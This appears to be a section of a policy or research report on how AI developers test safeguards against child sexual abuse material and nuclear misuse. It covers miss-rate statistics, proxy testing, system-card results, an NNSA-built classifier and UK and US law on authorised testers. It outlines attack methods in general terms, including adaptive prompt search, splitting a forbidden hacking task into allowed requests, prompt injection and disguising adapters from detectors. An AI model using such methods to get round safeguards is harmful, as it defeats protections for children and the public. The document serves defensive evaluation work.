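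### Attackers who adapt

The bound also assumes that an attacker picks prompts at random, as the test did. Even such an attacker could expect to break a defence whose miss rate was at the bound, given as many attempts as the developer had tests. By the query formula given earlier, an attacker with a 0.1% success rate has a 95% chance of at least one success in about 3,000 attempts.

An attacker who learns from each response needs far fewer attempts than one who chooses prompts at random. Suppose a prompt involves ten choices with two options each, such as whether to write formally, and exactly one of the 1,024 combinations gets past the defence. The miss rate on random prompts is 0.098%, just inside the bound, and an attacker choosing at random would need about 3,070 attempts for a 95% chance of success. But if each correct choice makes the refusal slightly weaker, an attacker can change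 one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and succeed within 11 attempts. The developer correctly calculated the miss rate for the average prompt, but that rate doesn't show how quickly this attacker can find the worst one.

Adapter detectors with similar test scores can respond very differently to an attack. On lawful adapters from a public platform, Suriyakumar and colleagues' Gaussian probing had an AUROC of 0.924, and a competing method based on raw weights had 0.920. The researchers then rescaled the adapters so that the size of the changes in each layer no longer revealed anything, which someone hiding an adapter's purpose could also do. The raw-weight method's AUROC fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.943. The raw-weight method had relied partly on the different settings that people tend to use when training adult-content adapters.

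Developers can test adaptive attacks thoroughly where the law lets them produce the harmful result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an automated attacker for cybersecurity. The attacker, a language model without refusal training, may call the defended model up to 400 times. It is notified when the safeguards block a request and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. A program then checks whether the resulting attack works in an isolated environment.

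The card doesn't describe an attacker of this kind for child safety. In the longer child-safety tests, another Claude model plays the user, following instructions from policy experts and responding to what the tested model writes. This is more realistic than a fixed list of prompts, but it doesn't search for the defence's weakest point.

The cybersecurity tests also revealed a weakness that a per-request miss rate would not measure. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, split hacking tasks into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. In four sessions, its testers obtained a working exploit without showing the defended model the overall aim, after a less capable model had supplied the critical parts. Lawful concepts can likewise be combined into a forbidden image, or lawful answers into a forbidden plan, so a defence that judges every request correctly may still fail to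 prevent the harm.

Anthropic (2026) reports how often prompt injection succeeds over repeated attempts. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. On one benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for the newer Haiku 5.5. Such figures are more useful than a single average because readers can compare them with the number of attempts a real attacker could make. A child-safety test could use the same format with lawful text prompts.

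### Red teaming with lawful stand-ins

According to Kale and colleagues, some developers handle the legal risk of red teaming for CSAM by testing proxy concepts, while others avoid this red teaming entirely. The Technology Coalition, whose July 2026 guidance favours lawful proxies, wants child protection specialists to help decide which risks a company can test directly and which need a proxy. It also advises companies to agree on reporting procedures beforehand, since even a lawful test may unexpectedly produce illegal material.

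Much of the guidance concerns how to read the results. A count of failures means little without the number of attempts, because 500 harmful outputs is a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in ten million. A rising count may mean the testers have improved. The Coalition worries that outsiders who focus on the total will discourage companies from looking hard for failures or publishing them.

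The guidance also distinguishes manual testing from automated testing. Skilled people can find new kinds of attack, but they choose their prompts deliberately, and the Coalition notes that such tests generally do not aim to be statistically representative, so the zero-failure bound does not apply to them. If experts spend a week attacking a model and find nothing, that is evidence of its strength, but it cannot be converted into a miss rate. Automated testing can support a bound for the distribution the program samples from, but the program may never try a new strategy.

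Companies' public reports contain even less about misses. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies report how much abuse material and how many offending accounts they identified, and how many reports they sent to the authorities. It also suggests separate figures for training data and red teaming, and counts of the prompts that a model rejected. All of these figures count what the company found, so a company whose detectors missed everything would report zeros, as would a company with no offenders among its users.

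### Published results on child safety

Anthropic's card gives unusually specific figures for child safety. The table compares Claude Fable 5.1 with three earlier models. "API" means the model without a system prompt (standing instructions before the user's messages), and "claude.ai" is Anthropic's chat service, which has one.

| Model | Safe answers to single harmful requests, API | Benign requests refused, API | Long conversations handled properly, API | Long conversations handled properly, claude.ai |
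|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 0.15% | 86% | 99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 0.63% | 88% | 96% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 88% | 98% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.1% of single requests but 16% of long conversations. The tests use different grading rules, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large shows that the failure rate depends heavily on the kind of test. A developer with only the single-request results would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong.

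Anthropic reports that the model sometimes accepted an academic or protective reason for a question and gave specific details about grooming tactics. Anthropic judges that these details offer offenders no meaningful help because the protective literature already contains them. The model also gave some technical help in a few conversations about building systems to generate or distribute abusive content. Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so the complete system may do better.

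The perfect score on claude.ai does not rule out failures. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 6 points for the 84% score. If that is a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 140 independent conversations. If the claude.ai test was the same size, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. The conversations may not be independent, which would raise this limit. A newer Anthropic test, on influence operations, uses 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the child-safety test had 14 such scenarios, and the conversations in each always succeeded or failed together, the failure rate could be as high as about 19%.

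The good result on claude.ai also depends on its system prompt. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 had already noted room for improvement in child safety, and changes to the system prompt largely addressed this. Companies that build their own products on the API have to write comparable instructions themselves, which Anthropic encourages.

These models produce only text, so the results do not show whether an image generator can make CSAM. They also do not show how closely the simulated users resemble offenders. The lawful tests can measure how the model behaves in conversations that experts thought of, which is a substantial part of the problem for text models.

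### Published results on nuclear weapons

Much less is public about nuclear risk. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to assess its models and build a classifier for conversations about nuclear topics. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* (2025) reports that the classifier was 96% accurate and that more than 300 synthetic prompts were written to validate it. The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts on test prompts, which a company without clearance could not reliably do.

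An accuracy figure combines misses with false positives. If the classifier made 12 errors on 300 prompts, half of which were concerning, its miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 8%. Because of sampling error, the overall error rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. Accuracy on synthetic prompts does not establish how the classifier performs on real conversations, including those with attackers who know about it. It also does not measure what the model could reveal if the classifier failed.

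Anthropic states that it assesses nuclear and radiological threats from its frontier models under its compliance framework. But the September 2026 card has long sections on chemical and biological weapons and none on nuclear weapons. The weapons results in Anthropic's October summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also cover only chemistry and biology. Anthropic may well have left out the nuclear results for secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model got right could be sensitive. The public therefore has to trust that the assessments took place and went well.

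Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. It increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. The grading may reject some valid approaches and accept designs that would not produce a working virus. Better statistics would not resolve this doubt, because the proxy itself may measure the wrong thing.

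All these tests assume that the defence is switched on. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 comes close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed that biological filters had been inactive on contractors' traffic for 11 months. The filters' test scores could not have revealed this, and even an organisation with access to every prohibited example could have missed it, because finding it required checks on the running system.

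### How much weight this evidence can bear

The best argument for relying on proxy tests is that failures on them are informative. Suppose a developer thinks a defence has a 50% chance of working on the real harm. A defence that works would pass the proxy test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 60% of the time, because the proxy is easier. The developer should then raise its estimate to 61% after a pass and lower it to 11% after a failure. Proxy tests can therefore eliminate many bad defences even when they provide only modest support for good ones. A company that refuses to test until it can test perfectly leaves its users exposed to weaknesses it could have found lawfully.

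Proxy tests are also common in other fields. Car makers use dummies instead of people in crash tests, and the tests are still useful. But engineers can compare the injuries they predict from dummies with those in real accidents, and correct the dummies. A developer working on CSAM usually receives no comparable data from real cases, so an error in its proxy can persist through many rounds of testing.

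Repeated testing makes this worse. If a developer tries 20 versions of a defence and keeps the one with the best proxy score, it may be selecting for features peculiar to the proxy. In one comparison in the Polish hotline study, the classifier that scored better on lawful pornography did much worse on the hotline's images. Passing more tests on similar proxies adds little support, because the proxies may all share the same flaw. Tests on proxies that differ from the harm in different ways are more valuable, since a defence is less likely to pass all of them for the wrong reason.

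The standard of evidence required also depends on the harm. A modest failure rate might be tolerable for spam, but proxy evidence cannot provide the strict guarantees needed for CSAM. Proxy evidence can justify choosing one defence over another, or delaying a release after a bad result. It is not enough to justify publishing a model's weights on the grounds that the model cannot produce the material, because the developer could not withdraw the model if the assumption behind the proxy turned out to be wrong.

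A small number of real tests would provide direct evidence about the harm itself, which proxies cannot. If an authorised organisation drew 59 real examples at random from the cases a detector will be used on, and the detector caught them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 5%. With 299 examples, all caught, the bound would be 1%. These bounds would still not cover an adaptive attacker or next year's material.

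## Letting authorised bodies hold the examples

Hotlines, police forces and weapons agencies are allowed to hold material that developers are not. They can use it to train a defence, test it or advise on it, then share the result with the developer without handing over the examples.

### What an authorised body can pass on

The table runs roughly from the form that reveals least about the harm to the one that reveals most:

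| Passed to the developer | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test verdict | Whether one defence passed | Why it failed |
| Hashes | Whether a file is already on a list | Anything about new material |
| Trained detector | Whether a new item resembles the examples | The reasons for each decision |
| Written risk indicators | General signs that experts look for | Details the experts hold back |
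| Embeddings | A numerical summary of each example | Whatever the summary does not record |

The order can change with the details. A carelessly written list of indicators could reveal more than a set of embeddings.

Hashes are the most established form. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel does, so child-protection databases also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes a picture. British border officers can scan a phone for files in a police database in about 15 seconds, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The officer gets an alert without seeing any images. According to the factsheet, the scan misses abuse images that nobody has yet added to the database. Every image an AI model generates is new, so a developer can use hashes to clean training data but not to screen the model's output.

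Regulators increasingly expect more than hash matching. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, requires pornography sites to match files against hashes of known CSAM, according to International Business Times UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown as UK Forces Platforms To Hunt Down* (2026). From February 2027, if Parliament approves, large platforms will also have to detect CSAM that has not been hashed, though only in content that users share publicly, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026).

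A hotline could give a developer embeddings of its images to train such a detector. The detector would work only on images converted by the same encoder, and it could not learn from anything the encoder had discarded, such as subtle signs of age. The embeddings would also need protection, because they may retain enough detail for someone to reconstruct a rough version of an image.

Alternatively, the authorised body can train the detector itself and hand it over. An offender who obtained a copy could keep altering an image until the detector no longer flagged it, so the body might prefer to run the detector on its own servers and limit the number of queries. Either arrangement slows development. According to Mithani, when a model does badly, engineers at Thorn have to wait for feedback from partners that are allowed to store and review CSAM.

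### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a nuclear classifier

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is the best-documented case of an agency passing on written indicators. Anthropic describes the process in four steps:

1. Staff from the NNSA spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The agency used what it had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators. These help to separate conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with the company.
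3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

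The synthetic prompts solved a problem for both sides, because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, since the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed account for the entire 3.8% error rate. For example, a set of 316 prompts, with 231 concerning and 85 benign, would fit the published figures if the classifier missed 12.

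With those numbers, the 95% range for the miss rate would be about 3% to 9%. Even with no false positives in 85 benign prompts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.5%, or 35 of every 1,000 innocent conversations about nuclear topics. Anthropic takes the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 85 benign prompts are too few to support that conclusion.

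The test may also have been easier than one with new prompts. Anthropic refined the classifier after each round of feedback and does not say whether it wrote new prompts for the final round. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier. If the two sets overlapped, or came from the same few examples, the published figures would overstate how well the classifier works.

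Anthropic then ran the classifier on some real Claude traffic, where it did produce false positives. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than another synthetic test, because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic does not report the number of these prompts or the classifier's miss rate on real traffic.

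The agency's knowledge reached the classifier only through the indicators, the example prompts and the label checks. A conversation that only someone with classified knowledge would recognise as dangerous could still get past the classifier. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

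### Britain's defence for authorised testers

Image generators pose a different problem, because testing whether one can produce CSAM can involve creating it. On 12 November 2025 the British government announced that it would let selected organisations run such tests without committing a crime. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

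The proposal became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the two sections came into force on 29 June. But a developer in Britain faces the same legal risk as before until a minister writes regulations that create the defence, Parliament approves them, and the minister then authorises particular testers.

There appear to be no news reports of regulations, authorised testers or completed tests under the Act, which is weak evidence that none exist. The regulations need a vote, but according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), individual authorisations do not go before Parliament, so they could attract little attention.

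The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation and let the minister suspend or withdraw it. They may also require testers to pay fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government left these details out of the Act because it expects both the technology and the list of testers to change. It also promised to set up a group of AI and child-safety experts to help design support for the researchers and safeguards against leaks.

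The defence could cover a wide range of tests. Section 112 lists 12 legal provisions for England and Wales alone, including those on making indecent images of children and possessing guidance on child abuse. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explains that the government wanted the defence to cover tests for grooming advice, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

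The list also includes a new offence covering models made or adapted to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Regulations could therefore protect a tester who examines such models, and perhaps one who fine-tunes an ordinary model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed.

The defence covers detectors less clearly. The Act defines testing as investigating whether technology can create prohibited material, or was made or adapted to do so. Under that definition, a developer could probably use a detector to check a generator's output during an authorised test, but the defence does not clearly extend to collecting CSAM to train a guardrail. The defence also applies only to offences under UK law, so an American company would still have to consider American law.

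### The AISI and Thorn recommended practice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, helped shape the testing law. In December 2025, it and Thorn published recommendations on what developers and model-hosting platforms should do about AI-generated CSAM. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes them as guidance on how to act on test results and manage risks that the tests do not cover. The recommendations include how to make models harder to prompt or adapt for abuse, and how hosting platforms should monitor and control access. They also list unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting CSAM in training data and model outputs.

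AISI expects only a small number of organisations to receive authorisation. It also warns that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders run on their own machines. An authorised test could show that a released model responds safely to prompts but reveal little about what offenders could modify it to do.

The recommendations are voluntary. When a member of Parliament asked whether the government would make them mandatory, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that it had ruled out no option, but he announced no new duty. He added that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed up to the principles of earlier versions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Thorn (2025) argues that technical standards can lead to consistent practice and allow outsiders to audit companies. For CSAM, though, the auditors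 would also need permission to examine what a test produced.

### The American debate after the Grok images

The United States has no federal equivalent of the British defence. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own laws on possessing CSAM, but Mithani points out that these exemptions do not protect testers from stricter federal law. The First Amendment protects some sexual images that show no real child, but according to Lawfare it does not protect obscene images, which include nearly all sexually explicit images of children. A tester also cannot be sure in advance that a model's output will not resemble a real child.

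The issue received much more attention after Christmas 2025, when Elon Musk announced image editing for Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users of X asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, leaving them in bikinis or less, and Grok often produced the images. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot. X later restricted such edits where they are illegal, but the separate Grok app still produced explicit images, as Landers, Cuevas and Craig report in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

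Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, used the episode to argue for a safe harbour, a law that protects people who test models responsibly. In *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, published in the New York Times, Pfefferkorn (2026) wrote that companies should test how users can manipulate their models into producing illegal sexual content. She argued that current law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and called for immediate hearings in Congress.

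The Grok episode supports her case only in part. xAI could have discovered that Grok would undress people on request by testing the feature on photographs of consenting adults, without needing permission to create CSAM. A safe harbour would matter more for testing whether a determined attacker can still get CSAM from a model that refuses such requests. Outside testers also hold back for reasons other than the law. Briefly's *Musk claims Grok made "literally zero" naked child sex images* reports that the research group AI Forensics considered it unethical to test the editing button at all.

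Pfefferkorn and Mithani consider several ways to protect testers:

- Congress could pass a narrow statute, which would be the most durable solution. Pfefferkorn recommends a short bill like the REPORT Act of 2024, which lengthened the time that companies must keep CSAM reports and passed without much opposition.
- The Department of Justice could promise publicly not to prosecute responsible testers. It did something similar in 2022 for security researchers who break into computer systems in good faith.
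- The president could issue an executive order, but a later president could revoke it. A Justice Department policy has the same weakness.
- Individual companies could make private agreements with the department, which would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

Pfefferkorn also met a political objection in Congress, where some people see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. The reply is that the protection would cover the testing, and companies would remain responsible for what their products do.

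No federal safe harbour appears to have become law since. A bill from July 2025, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage developers to remove known CSAM from training data and report it. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports that the bill would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith. That protection seems to cover cleaning datasets, not generating test images.

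The SAFE KIDS Act, which two senators introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot providers to assess risks continually and would ban the generation of sexual deepfakes, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*. A duty to assess risks could increase the pressure on companies to test without reducing the legal risk of testing.

### Objections to authorised testing

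Testing a generator directly can create new abuse images, some of which may resemble real children, and somebody may have to look at them. Testers can reduce this exposure by having a program grade the images and delete them immediately. A person would then review only a small sample to measure how often the program is wrong. Testers can answer some questions without making any images, as the Gaussian probing of adapters showed. These measures would not remove the harm entirely, so it makes sense to restrict direct tests to questions that lawful proxies cannot answer.

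Offenders might also pose as safety researchers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting protection to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. Britain has gone further by requiring the government to authorise each tester. Lord Hanson, the minister responsible, promised strict oversight and mandatory safeguards in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Making illegal images for private use is also not testing technology as the Act defines it, so the defence should not cover it. An authorised organisation could still employ an offender or leak material by accident. Authorising few testers lowers that risk but limits how many models they can examine.

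Some people object that the British measure is too weak because it allows testing without requiring it, and careless companies are the least likely to volunteer. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes a demand that AI developers be required to use the new power. But a requirement would be hard to enforce before there are enough authorised testers, and a small developer could not easily build its own secure facility. A government could instead require developers to submit their most capable image models to an authorised body, though this would still leave out developers who publish models anonymously or from another country.

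Outsiders also can do little to check a verdict. An authorised body cannot publish its examples, and a detailed account of a failure might show offenders what to try. A company that tests its own model has an interest in a good result. An authorised body could at least publish the number of tests, how it chose them, and the error rates. It could also publish a hash of the sealed test set before testing, so that a second authorised body could later confirm that nobody had changed the set. If two independent bodies reached the same verdict, people would have more reason to trust it, although they would still be relying on institutions that work largely in secret.

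### What a single sealed test would add

Even a small test on real examples can be more informative than several proxy tests. In the earlier calculation, passing a proxy test raised a developer's confidence in a defence from 50% to 61%. Suppose the defence is a detector, and that a good one misses 1% of the real harm while a bad one misses 20%. An authorised body draws ten real examples at random, and the detector catches them all. A good detector would do this about 90% of the time and a bad one about 11%, so the developer's confidence should rise from 61% to 93%. If the detector missed two of the ten, that confidence should instead fall to about 2%.

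The developer would need to pass five more proxy tests to reach the same confidence, and more if the proxies shared any flaws.

A sealed test can also improve later proxy tests if the body returns an error rate instead of a pass or fail. A developer who learns that a detector misses 2% of the proxy examples and 12% of the real ones knows that the proxy was much too easy, and can look for a harder one before building the next version. One comparison does not establish a fixed ratio between the two rates, though, since another detector might fail on different material.

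When an authorised tester tries to make an image generator produce CSAM, one success is much stronger evidence than many failures. A single illegal image shows that the model can produce CSAM, whatever the proxy tests found. If 299 independent attempts produce none, that method of attack could still succeed as often as 1% of the time, and an offender might know a better one.

A sealed test is also less informative when a developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose the developer may submit up to ten versions until one catches all 299 examples, and learns only that the earlier ones failed. The upper bound on the miss rate then rises from 1% to about 1.8%, and the body would need 528 examples to bring it back to 1%. If the body also described the examples each version had missed, it would need a fresh set for every version.
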